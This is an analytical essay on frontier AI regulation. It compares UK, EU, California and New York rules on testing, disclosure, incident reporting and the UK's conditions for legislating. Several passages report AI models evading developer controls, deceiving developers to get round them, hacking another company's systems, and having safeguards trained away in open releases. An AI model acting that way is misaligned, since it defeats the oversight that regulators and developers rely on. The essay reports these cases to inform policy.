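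Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government, combines a threshold for training compute with a test of company size. The rules would apply to a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a company that builds very powerful models before it has much revenue.

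Company size would be a poor test on its own, because it would cover rich companies with harmless models and miss a small laboratory with unusually efficient methods. Even a test that combined size with compute would exempt that laboratory, however dangerous its model was. This gap would become clear if a company below the financial limits released a model as capable as those of the companies above them. Companies might also move their AI work into separate subsidiaries to stay under the limits. SB 53's revenue test for large developers guards against this by counting the revenue of affiliated companies.

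Anthropic recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, Anthropic's proposed cut in the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about 15 months of progress, so an annual review is not excessive. The company also accepts that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make sense.

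### Combining compute and capability

The UK government favoured combining compute and capability tests, but left open the question of what a "compound threshold" would look like. If the law covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, a highly capable model could escape it by being trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold. If exceeding either threshold were enough, the law would cover that model, but also large models that had shown no dangerous capabilities.

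A better arrangement would use compute first and test results second. A developer planning a training run above a certain amount of compute would have to take basic precautions and test the model, and the results would determine whether the developer faced stricter duties. This fits the government's reasoning well, because it relies on compute only until testing provides better evidence of the model's capabilities.

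Nobody would have to test a model below the compute threshold, so the first sign that it had been wrongly left out might be that it causes harm. Lowering the threshold would reduce this risk but require more tests on models that turn out to be harmless. A regulator could also have the power, as the European Commission does, to apply the rules to particular models below the threshold. It would need a way to find them, perhaps through outside researchers' tests or incident reports. Under any of these arrangements, much would depend on how demanding the duty to test was and who checked the results.

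## Choosing the duties: transparency, testing before release and accountability

The UK government set out ideas for duties on developers of highly capable general-purpose AI across several chapters of its February 2024 response. It backed some of these ideas much more firmly than others, but it did not draft a duty to test or any other duty.

The UK government was firmest about the aim of any new obligations. It wrote that they "would" ensure that developers followed the principles of the 2023 white paper, including safety, security, transparency, fairness and accountability. It did not mention the remaining principle, contestability and redress.

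The government then gave examples of what the obligations "could" include. Developers might have to disclose information, for instance about their training data. They might have duties on risk management, accountability and corporate governance, or have to act against particular harms, such as misuse or unfair bias. Elsewhere in the paper, the government was more cautious about the same measures, writing that it was exploring "if and how" to introduce them. It added that binding requirements might involve new powers for regulators.

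The strictest ideas had the least support. Respondents to the consultation had suggested pre-market permits and licences for models, and the government listed both among the obligations it was exploring, but didn't describe how either would work. Ministers also asked at what stage a pause in development might be necessary. They hoped that experience with voluntary measures would help build agreement on whether it could ever be right to stop work on a particular system. Only a few respondents had supported moratoriums, bans or limits.

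Ministers saw "an emerging consensus on the need to explore" tests and risk assessments before the release of the most powerful systems, but this fell some way short of proposing a duty. In its reply to respondents, the UK government went further and called for a thorough risk assessment of any powerful and potentially dangerous system before its release. It did not say who should carry out the assessment or what should happen if the results were bad.

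The government ended its proposals with ten groups of questions, some of them about enforcement, civil and criminal liability, and controls on open release. Developers could not tell from the paper whether they would have to publish some documents or face a regulator with the power to block a launch.

### Disclosing training data

Training data was the government's only example of what these developers might have to disclose. Much of the pressure for disclosure came from a copyright dispute. Creative businesses objected to developers using their work on a large scale to train models, while developers wanted easy access to large, high-quality datasets. The Intellectual Property Office had brought the two sides together to write a voluntary code, but by February 2024 the government had concluded that they would not agree on one. Ministers took over the talks and promised to explore ways for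 rights holders to find out whether developers were using their work.

A novelist can't find out whether a model was trained on their work from a statement that it learned from "books and websites". The disclosure would have to be public, or at least searchable, and detailed enough to identify particular works or sources. It would give the novelist grounds to ask for payment or go to court, though it would not settle whether the developer had acted lawfully.

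Safety requires different information. A tester would want to know whether the training data included methods for growing dangerous viruses or working code for cyber-attacks, and what the developer had filtered out. It would be better to give this information to a regulator or AISI than to the public, because a published guide to the most dangerous files would help people who want to cause harm.

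Companies that build on a model also have reasons to ask about its training data. Quantum, the recruitment software company in the government's hypothetical case, would have benefited from knowing that its foundation model had learned from old employment records, and whose records they were. Around a fifth of those who answered the consultation's questions on foundation models had concerns about data, including whether it was good enough, suited to later uses and lawfully obtained. They also pointed out that training data had no clear definition, technical standards or benchmarks. A law would need to specify, for example, whether the term covers text that one model generates to train another.

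One document would not serve all these readers well. The list that rights holders want might reveal trade secrets. A summary short enough to read could easily omit what matters for safety, since even a millionth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would fill more than a hundred books.

The EU chose public disclosure in its AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. Large companies must name the top 10% of the web domains they collected material from, ranked by amount of content. A national newspaper can probably find itself on such a list, but the owner of a small website may not learn whether their site was used.

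California deals with training data in a separate law. According to the official summary of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers of generative AI already had to post documentation about their training data on their websites by January 2026. SB 53 itself requires a report with each new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses, supported languages and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments. The report need not mention training data.

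### Three ways to require tests before release

In a survey of nine countries, most respondents in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI. Support ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. The UK government cited the survey in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, published shortly before the Bletchley summit. A law can require such tests in several ways, which differ in who does the testing and who can act on the results.

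The least demanding law would leave testing to the developer. It would name the dangers to test for, require tests before release and after major changes, and make the company keep records. Developers know their own models best and can start testing during training. But they also choose the tests, decide how thorough to be and make money from an early release. Lawmakers can reduce this conflict of interest by requiring an outside evaluator or by penalising false accounts of the results, although an evaluator whom the developer selects and pays still has a reason to be lenient.

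A stronger law would give a public body such as AISI the right to test models itself. That right would need to cover more than the finished product, because to find out what a model can do, testers may need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. To judge the safeguards, they need the version the public will use. The law would also have to specify how long before launch testers get access, how they protect the company's secrets, and whether the company can release the model before they have finished.

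With compulsory access, testers would no longer depend on companies' goodwill, but they would not be faster or more numerous. They might have a few weeks with a model that its developer had studied for months. They also could not stop a release unless the law gave someone that power. If a foreign developer refused access, British officials could not simply enter its offices. They could threaten penalties on its British business, but it might then stop offering the model in the UK.

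Under a system of permits or licences, a regulator could stop a release, which has the advantage of giving a bad test result a definite consequence. A permit usually applies to a product, such as a new medicine, while a licence can apply to a company and might cover training as well as sales. Under either system, someone has to write a standard that models must meet, reach decisions within a reasonable time and hear appeals. Developers change their models often, so the rules would also have to define which changes need fresh approval. Large companies could absorb the cost and delay more easily than new ones, and the government wanted to avoid barriers to entry.

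A standard of this kind is hard to write because nobody knows how to show that a model is safe. Tests can reveal a danger much more easily than they can rule one out. The UK government said it would not let AISI certify models because it was "not clear that available techniques could justify" such a firm conclusion.

Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get a model to help with a weapon, and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5%:

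(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But at a rate just under that, a million similar requests would still produce almost 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that criminals would make the same kinds of attempt as the testers, whereas a determined attacker will look for methods that nobody has tried.

A regulator could avoid vouching for a model's safety by certifying only that the developer had run the required tests and that the results stayed within set limits. An annual vehicle inspection similarly shows that the brakes worked on the day of the test. The public might still take a permit as a guarantee of safety, and a developer facing a lawsuit would cite it in its defence.

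Even a perfect test just before release would come too late for some dangers, because a company may already have used the model internally for months. During that time, the model could evade its controls or someone could steal it. California and New York therefore require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months by default. A developer in California can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office must agree to it.

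### Open release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses most of this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. Anyone can then keep a copy, run it privately and train it further, for example so that it stops refusing requests.

The tests before an open release are therefore the last ones that the developer can fully act on. When a model runs on the company's own servers, a weakness found a month after launch is still worth reporting, because the company can fix it for everyone. Tests before an open release also have to be harder, because testers need to find out what a skilled person could turn the model into. They should try removing its safeguards and training it on dangerous material.

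The UK government thought open release had been good overall for innovation, transparency and accountability, and that some openness was critical to scientific progress. Outside researchers can examine an open model and find faults that its developer missed, and small companies can adapt it without depending on a large supplier. The government also thought open access could help reduce some of the risks from highly capable AI, but accepted that it could make misuse worse. Respondents to the consultation were divided: about as many worried about wider access as wanted to protect open-source AI.

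The government tentatively suggested letting test results influence how a developer released a model. A developer might publish the weights of a model that gave no useful help with weapons, but might have to keep a model that gave serious help on its own servers, or share it only with researchers the developer had vetted. Ministers asked which capabilities should trigger such controls and what harm the controls might do.

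Such controls would affect companies that publish their models' weights much more than others. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to a bad test result by adding safeguards, but one that publishes the weights cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove, so it may have to train the model differently or give up the open release. British controls also would not stop people in Britain from downloading a model that a foreign company had published elsewhere, so they would achieve little without similar rules in the countries where developers are based.

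Developers might also argue that their model adds no risk because a rival's open model can already do the same things. California and New York limit this argument. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information only if it is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

### Holding companies to account

The government grouped risk management, accountability and corporate governance together without defining any of them. A risk management duty would require a developer to decide in advance which capabilities it considers worrying, how to look for them and what to do if it finds them. A law could set the limits, or let each company set its own and then enforce those limits.

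California chose the second course. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. This lets the rules improve as the company learns, but the risk of a penalty also gives the company a reason to promise little. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

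Officials could detect some breaches by comparing the framework with what the company publishes when it releases a model. They would rarely learn from those documents that a manager had ignored a worrying result or shortened a test to meet a deadline.

Corporate governance duties are meant to make such failures less likely and easier to discover. A company might have to name an executive responsible for safety, or let its safety team report directly to the board rather than through the managers who want to launch. The UK government also asked whether developers should have to consider and reduce risks "to society or humanity at large". Directors of British companies already have to consider how their decisions affect the community, but their main duty is to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. British company law does not govern the boards of American companies,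 so such a duty would have to apply to them as a condition of doing business in the UK.

Employees are often the only people who can see a governance failure. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

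Legal liability would give a developer a financial reason to be careful, even without a regulator's supervision. Ministers found that existing law rarely applied to these developers, and asked whether civil or criminal liability needed to change. Civil claims usually begin only after someone has suffered harm, and the victim must show that the model caused it. Duties to keep and disclose records would therefore help claimants as well as regulators. A criminal offence could apply before any harm occurred, for example to a manager who lied about test results, but prosecutors would have to prove what the manager knew.

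Neither SB 53 nor New York's equivalent gives victims a new right to compensation. In both states the attorney general sues for penalties, and New York's law expressly creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations. The EU has gone further with a separate directive on product liability, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data but not discrimination, so it would not help Ms Smith, the rejected job applicant in the British government's example.

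### Making voluntary practices compulsory

Ministers already had a list of practices that could become duties. In October 2023 the UK government had published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide to nine practices that companies could use in their safety policies. Some companies were already following several of these, while other practices were still ideas that academics and civil society groups were discussing. At Donelan's request, seven frontier AI companies published their safety policies before the Bletchley summit.

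The guide's first practice, "responsible capability scaling", means planning how precautions will increase as models become more capable. A law can turn this into a duty to publish a framework and follow it. Evaluations and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, could become a duty to test. Reporting information about models could become a duty to publish some facts and give more sensitive ones to the government. Security controls could become a minimum standard for protecting model weights, and inspectors could check compliance by trying to break in.

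Two other practices would be fairly easy to turn into duties. Binding rules could require companies to give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, and to answer those reports within a fixed time. They could also require companies to check their training data for material likely to give a model dangerous abilities, and to keep records of what they removed.

The other three duties would be more difficult. A duty to monitor misuse suits a model that runs on the company's own servers, though the company would have to examine what its customers do. It makes little sense once people run copies on their own computers. Identifying AI-generated material depends on tools such as watermarks, and before relying on these, the UK government wanted to be sure that people could not easily override them. A duty to prioritise research on AI's risks would be the hardest to enforce. A law could require companies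 to spend a share of their research budgets on it, but they could comply by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

Some practices lose flexibility when they become law. A guide can describe promising ideas and let companies choose between them, but a court needs a minimum standard to decide whether a company has broken the rules. If lawmakers copy that minimum from current practice, it may soon be out of date.

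Lawmakers in California and New York found a way to reduce this problem by making safety frameworks compulsory but leaving most of the content to the companies. Lawmakers in both states noted that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every developer was providing consistent and sufficient information.

### Duties in the EU, California and New York

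By December 2026 the EU and several American states had enacted many of the duties that ministers had suggested. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and give businesses that build on their models the kind of information Quantum would have needed. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless they present systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

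The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how companies can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to find another way to show that it complies. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies normally send the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time they release it, and use independent evaluators unless certain exceptions apply.

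Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025, six months after the legislature passed it, and signed a revised version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The revision brought the law close to California's SB 53.

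| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public summary and a copyright policy | Nothing; a separate state law requires disclosure | Nothing |
| Testing before release | Developer must evaluate models with systemic risk | Large developer follows its own published methods and summarises the results | As in California, but must describe its methods "in detail" |
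| Access for public testers | Commission can demand access for an evaluation | None | None |
| Approval before release | None | None | None, but large developers must file a statement with the state |
| Risk management | Must assess and reduce systemic risks | Must publish and follow a framework | Must publish and follow a framework |
| Governance | Code asks for clear responsibilities for risk | Whistleblower protection and an anonymous channel | Must name owners and contacts |
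| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; Commission able to enforce since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

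None of these laws requires a regulator's approval before release. New York's filing requirement is in practice a register of developers, which also lets the state charge them for the cost of running it. It is a little like a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but the statement covers only such matters as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

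The EU comes closest to compulsory testing by a public body. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. However, it does not have to examine each new model before launch.

The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies concerned. Both states define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The EU's 3% would be at least 15 times as much. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties in both states, including reporting incidents, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

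Incident reporting was not among the examples in the February 2024 response, but it has become one of the most specific duties in all three places. Its value depends on what counts as an incident. In California and New York, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls can also count if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. The compute threshold was one obstacle to coverage, but a model could also break into another company's systems and do serious damage without meeting the definition of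 an incident.

There is still a good argument for starting with disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank study of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while public bodies check their claims. That approach should give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. One of the report's twelve co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives California's incident reports.

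So far California has relied more on trusting AI developers than on checking what they do. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Neither the final law nor New York's requires independent audits. Ziosi and co-authors accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

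California has since moved towards independent checks. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one new law that creates a voluntary system of approved auditors and another that will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. Moses also notes that no California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

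In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans after alarm over incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The bill would have required safety tests, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. The agencies had until 16 November to recommend whether to require independent verification and emergency shutdown controls, place auditors inside companies and widen incident reporting.

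Britain had no law requiring companies to publish frameworks or report incidents, but it had AISI, a public body that could test frontier models itself. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for such a body. The most distinctive duty British ministers could impose on companies was therefore to give AISI access to their models, but ministers first wanted to know whether companies would cooperate without a legal requirement.

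## The conditions to be met before legislating

Paragraph 76 of the UK government's February 2024 response set out five conditions for legislating. The government would consider binding measures if it determined that the precautions already in place were no longer adequate, and if it had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way. Before legislating, ministers also wanted to know whether AI companies would cooperate voluntarily.

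The government would "only consider" legislation if it was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if it judged that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. Before legislating, it would also have to be confident that mandatory measures could reduce risk significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

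The government wrote that the conditions about voluntary measures and existing powers apply to "any decision to legislate". These conditions reflect a general preference for passing a law only when milder measures would not work.

### The tests reported in January 2024

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that ministers would soon publish a series of tests for new AI laws. According to its unnamed sources, the government might legislate if AISI's systems failed to identify risks, if companies broke their voluntary commitments, or if companies resisted later updates to those commitments, such as requests for access to their code. Ministers would also need evidence that a law would reduce the risks without stifling innovation.

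The trade press expected fairly definite tests. Tech Monitor called them "thresholds" for new laws, and UKTN's *UK to publish tests to determine AI legislation* (2024) said their results could trigger legal intervention. A member of the House of Lords then asked how the government was choosing its criteria and how it would conduct the tests. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, the minister named no criteria, but replied that the government was willing to legislate if necessary and first had to understand the issues, with AISI's help.

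Of the reported tests, only the one about innovation appeared almost unchanged in paragraph 76, with competition added. The paragraph did not mention a failure by AISI or a company's resistance to new commitments. Ministers could act once they lost confidence that companies would keep their promises, even if no promise had been broken. This gave them more freedom to act early, but it made the condition harder for anyone else to check, because it depended on ministers' confidence, which journalists can't measure, rather than on events they can find out about, such as a company withholding a model from testers.

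The newspaper had also described events that might each lead to a law, whereas the government's published conditions all had to be met. Ministers may have retreated, or the newspaper's sources may have been simplifying or describing an early draft.

### The government's reasons for waiting

The UK government gave three reasons not to introduce binding measures too soon, even for a handful of companies. The measures might fail to deal with the risks, quickly go out of date, or stifle innovation and deprive people of AI's benefits. For example, Parliament might have required developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, only for the next models' most dangerous ability to be hacking. Companies would have spent money complying with the law while the greater danger went unexamined, and Parliament would then have had to find time to amend the law.

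Donelan had also argued in December 2023 that legislation would be too slow. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records her telling MPs that the next models would come out within six months, while a British law takes about a year on average. A new law would therefore come too late for those models, but voluntary agreements could cover them. She said that officials in Brussels had told her the EU's AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years, while the UK's institute could already evaluate models. She also said that Britain should understand the risks before "we lurch to legislate".

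In the February 2024 response, the UK government described its first challenge as "one of knowledge", because it did not fully understand what the most powerful systems could do. AISI would supply that knowledge, while officials would learn from voluntary measures what worked.

This is a good argument against writing a detailed rulebook too early, but a weaker one against a law meant to gather information. A law that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, or to give AISI access to their models, would help officials find out which dangers were real, so they would not need to know in advance. The government itself cited the American reporting rules as an early example of binding measures.

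How much a law harms innovation also depends on what it requires. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, asked Donelan how a one-clause Bill could stifle innovation if it only required regulators to have regard to the government's own principles. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that point alone when there were other AI issues to tackle. Her reply does not explain how the clause would harm innovation, though it may be a sensible view of how to use Parliament's time.

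Carnegie UK's *Response to House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry* (2024) favours the precautionary principle, which the charity says lets innovation flourish while protecting people as evidence of harm builds up. The principle does not identify which precautions have benefits that outweigh their drawbacks, so ministers would have needed other grounds for deciding what to put in a Bill. But it does draw attention to the harm the public may suffer if the government waits for better evidence and a model turns out to be dangerous.

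Ministers also had doubts about the voluntary measures they were relying on. They accepted that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. If more firms began building such systems, voluntary approaches would become "much harder" to govern. Ministers thought these measures could prove "incommensurate to the risk", in which case countries would want binding rules. One official told the Financial Times that the arrangement depended on goodwill, which existed at the time but "could always break down", and was "very character-dependent and CEO-dependent".

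The government therefore had reason to expect voluntary measures to become less reliable as the industry grew and its models became more powerful. If Parliament needs about a year to pass a law, a government that waits until mitigations are "no longer adequate" must rely on inadequate ones for that year. Donelan used the slowness of legislation to justify voluntary agreements, but it is also a reason to start drafting early. The Star's *UK starts drafting AI regulations for most powerful models* (2024) reported in April that officials had begun drafting, though no Bill was imminent.

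### How the conditions fit together

The most natural reading of paragraph 76 is that the conditions are cumulative. A government that followed it could not legislate unless all five held, but could still decide not to if they did. The wording is slightly awkward. One sentence suggests that inadequate mitigations and a targeted remedy would be enough for ministers to consider binding measures, but the next says that they would consider legislation only if two further conditions also held.

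Some of the conditions overlap, but they are not identical. Existing mitigations presumably include both voluntary measures and existing law, so evidence that either is failing also helps to show that mitigations are inadequate. But a regulator might have a suitable power that it has never used. Mitigations would then be inadequate in practice, but ministers could tell the regulator's critics that the regulator needed to act, rather than Parliament.

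The requirement to identify targeted interventions overlaps with the requirement that a law should reduce risk at an acceptable cost, but an intervention could meet only the first. For example, a licence for frontier developers could be narrowly targeted and make models safer, yet cost so much to obtain that no new company could enter the market.

The condition about voluntary measures has a more serious problem, because it covers whether companies would carry the measures out effectively but not whether the measures are strong enough. Suppose every developer gives AISI its models two weeks before release, as agreed, but testers need two months to find a dangerous ability. Ministers could be fully confident that developers will keep their promises. Read literally, the condition would then not be met, so ministers would not consider a law.

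Yet elsewhere in the response, the government said that countries would want binding measures if voluntary ones were too weak for the risk. Ministers could avoid this contradiction by reading "effectively" to mean that the measures must control the risk, and in an obvious case they probably would have. But a company that opposed legislation could point to the narrower reading and to its perfect record.

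### What happens if one company refuses

Ministers had to be confident about "all relevant parties", so serious doubt about a single company would be enough to satisfy this condition. It is probably the easiest of the five to satisfy. Suppose ten companies have promised to let AISI test their models, and ministers think that each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten will keep it is only about 60%:

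0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For 20 companies, the chance falls to about 36%. Ministers might therefore lack confidence in the arrangement as a whole even if they trusted almost every company in it. In practice, the companies also influence each other. A developer that sees a rival skip the tests and launch a month earlier has a reason to do the same.

This part of paragraph 76 is stricter on the industry than it first appears. That strictness is justified because the care taken by most developers cannot make up for one that releases a dangerous model.

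Even after a refusal, ministers would have to show that the risks were not under control, that no existing power could deal with them, and that a law would help at a reasonable cost. Clark suggested a simpler approach. He told PoliticsHome that the UK might need legislation if companies were clearly not complying.

Ministers might also decide that the company was not a "relevant" party, a term the government did not define. It could mean the companies that attended the Bletchley summit, every developer of highly capable general-purpose AI, or only those that offer their models in Britain. A foreign developer that had made no commitments and let anyone download its models ought to count as relevant, because people in Britain could use them. Its absence would strengthen the case that the voluntary arrangements were unreliable.

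However, the company most likely to satisfy the condition about voluntary measures could also weaken the case for a British law. If the law could not reach that company, it might mainly impose costs on developers that were already cooperating. Ministers would then struggle to meet another condition, which is to show that legislation would significantly reduce risk.

### Predicting a law without promising one

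The government predicted that every country, including the UK, would eventually have to legislate, but it gave no date and did not commit itself to legislating. Paragraph 76 promised only that ministers would "consider" binding measures under certain conditions.

The response's executive summary came closer to a promise, with the words "we will legislate when we are confident". But it left ministers to decide when they were confident enough, and if they never were, they could decline to legislate without breaking it.

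These statements were easy to mistake for a firmer commitment. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) said that the government "would bring forward legislation" if it became necessary, then quoted four of the five conditions, omitting the last, on innovation and competition. This turned a promise to consider legislation into a promise to introduce it, and made the conditions easier to satisfy. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the committee's report, still saw the government's position as postponement, calling it "the policy version of Manyana".

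The five conditions also did not bind later governments, which could legislate without first showing that they were met. Whittaker's *Governance of AI* reports that the next government told the same committee in January 2025 that it intended to legislate for developers of the most powerful models.

### A checklist for ministers

The UK government did not say what evidence would satisfy any of the conditions. The table lists some evidence that may be relevant and who might supply it.

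| Condition | Evidence that could satisfy it | Who could supply it | What the government left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing mitigations are no longer adequate | A dangerous ability that current safeguards do not control, or a serious incident | AISI, security agencies and developers | Which risks count, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Targeted interventions exist | Trials showing that a particular test or control reduces a risk | AISI and outside researchers | How strong the proof must be, and how narrow the measure |
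| Voluntary measures are unreliable | A refusal to share a model, or a developer that makes no commitments | AISI, from its dealings with companies | Which parties are relevant, and how much confidence is sufficient |
| Existing legal powers are not enough | A review comparing each risk with regulators' powers, or a failed enforcement case | Regulators and legal experts | Whether regulators must try their existing powers first |
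| A law would reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition | Estimates of costs and benefits, or experience of similar laws abroad | Economists, competition officials, and large and small companies | How much harm is undue, and how to weigh it against safety |

Ministers would make all five judgements themselves. They set no deadline, did not say how often they would review the evidence, and did not ask anyone independent to assess it. AISI could inform their decision, but it was part of Donelan's department.

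The response contained evidence on some of the conditions, but the government did not say which ones already held. It wrote that frontier developers were building systems that "outpace the ability of government and regulators to make them safe". On a plain reading, this means that existing mitigations were already inadequate. The government's analysis of existing law also suggested that regulators' powers might not be enough. The conditions about finding a good remedy and relying on companies in the meantime were therefore the most clearly unresolved.

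Even with more evidence, it would have been hard to say when mitigations had become inadequate. A House of Lords committee, whose findings Donelan (2024) reproduced in her reply of 17 April, had found "no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk". The committee used "catastrophic" to mean more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. Without such indicators, ministers could disagree about whether a model had become too dangerous even if testers reported that it had become much better at a dangerous task.

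To judge whether the condition about voluntary measures has been met, outsiders need to know which companies are cooperating. The Commons committee asked the government to name any models that AISI had been unable to access and to explain why. Whittaker reports that the next government described many details of AISI's work with developers as commercially sensitive and said it could not publish them. A company could therefore refuse a request without Parliament finding out.

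### Whether the conditions could ever hold

Ministers risked setting a condition that could never be met when they said they wanted full understanding before legislating. In late 2023 Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the Lords that the government opposed legislation developed "in advance of fully understanding" the technology's implications, according to Parallel Parliament. In April 2024 Donelan wrote that the government would not rush to legislate before it had "a full understanding of the evidence on risks and potential mitigations".

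The February 2024 response had instead referred to understanding that had "matured", and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows Camrose returning to "a mature understanding of risk" that May. Ministers seem to have treated "full" and "mature" understanding as equivalent, but full understanding is a much higher standard. Doctors understand many diseases maturely enough to treat them without understanding them fully. A government could also reach a mature understanding of AI's risks, but it could not expect a full one while companies kept releasing new models.

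When MPs asked for a formal analysis of gaps in regulators' powers, Donelan said AI was changing so quickly that "in a few months' time it might be totally different". She meant that officials should keep the analysis under constant review. But a government that wants full knowledge before legislating can always use the same reasoning to wait for the next model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister again pointed to AISI's work on understanding models "as they advance".

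The government's dependence on voluntary access also makes it harder to meet both conditions at once. If every company cooperates, AISI can gather good evidence about the risks, but ministers have little reason to doubt the voluntary measures. They would have a reason if companies stopped cooperating, but AISI may then lose the access it needs to show that the risks are serious. Both conditions could still be met if most companies cooperated and one did not, or if a serious incident provided the evidence, though in that case the law would come too late to prevent the incident.

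The condition about innovation could also block any law if ministers applied it too strictly, because every legal duty burdens someone. The word "unduly" prevents this by allowing a law to do some harm to innovation if it reduces risk enough. But without any indication of how much harm was acceptable, an opponent of a Bill could always say that the harm was undue.

There is still a reasonable case for leaving the decision to ministers' judgement. A precise trigger would have to rely on measurements that may soon lose their meaning, as a fixed threshold for training compute would have. Companies might also design their models or tests to stay just below it. If a danger appeared that nobody had thought to measure, a government with a formal list of triggers might wait for one of them despite having good reason to act. A general condition such as "no longer adequate" can cover such dangers.

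Legislating also means choosing how much risk the public should accept and what it should give up to reduce it. Testers can estimate the chance that a model will help a criminal, but they have no special authority to decide what chance is tolerable. Ministers answer to Parliament and voters for such decisions. Good evidence that a law would work may come before evidence of serious harm, and ministers with some discretion can consider both.

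This case depends on ministers explaining how they use their judgement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, thought that most of the government's questions about future regulation "will never be answered fully", and asked what "good enough" answers would look like. The government could have described the evidence that would persuade it without committing to a numerical threshold. For example, it could have said that it would prepare a Bill if a leading developer refused AISI access to a new model, or if testers repeatedly defeated the safeguards on a dangerous ability.

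The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the government to say more about its criteria for legislating, including any measures of model performance or training compute. It also proposed that the next government give Parliament a quarterly review of relevant advances in the technology and whether the criteria had been met. Ministers would still have decided whether to legislate, but if they chose to wait, they would have had to tell Parliament which criteria had not yet been met.

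## How companies, critics and Parliament received the response

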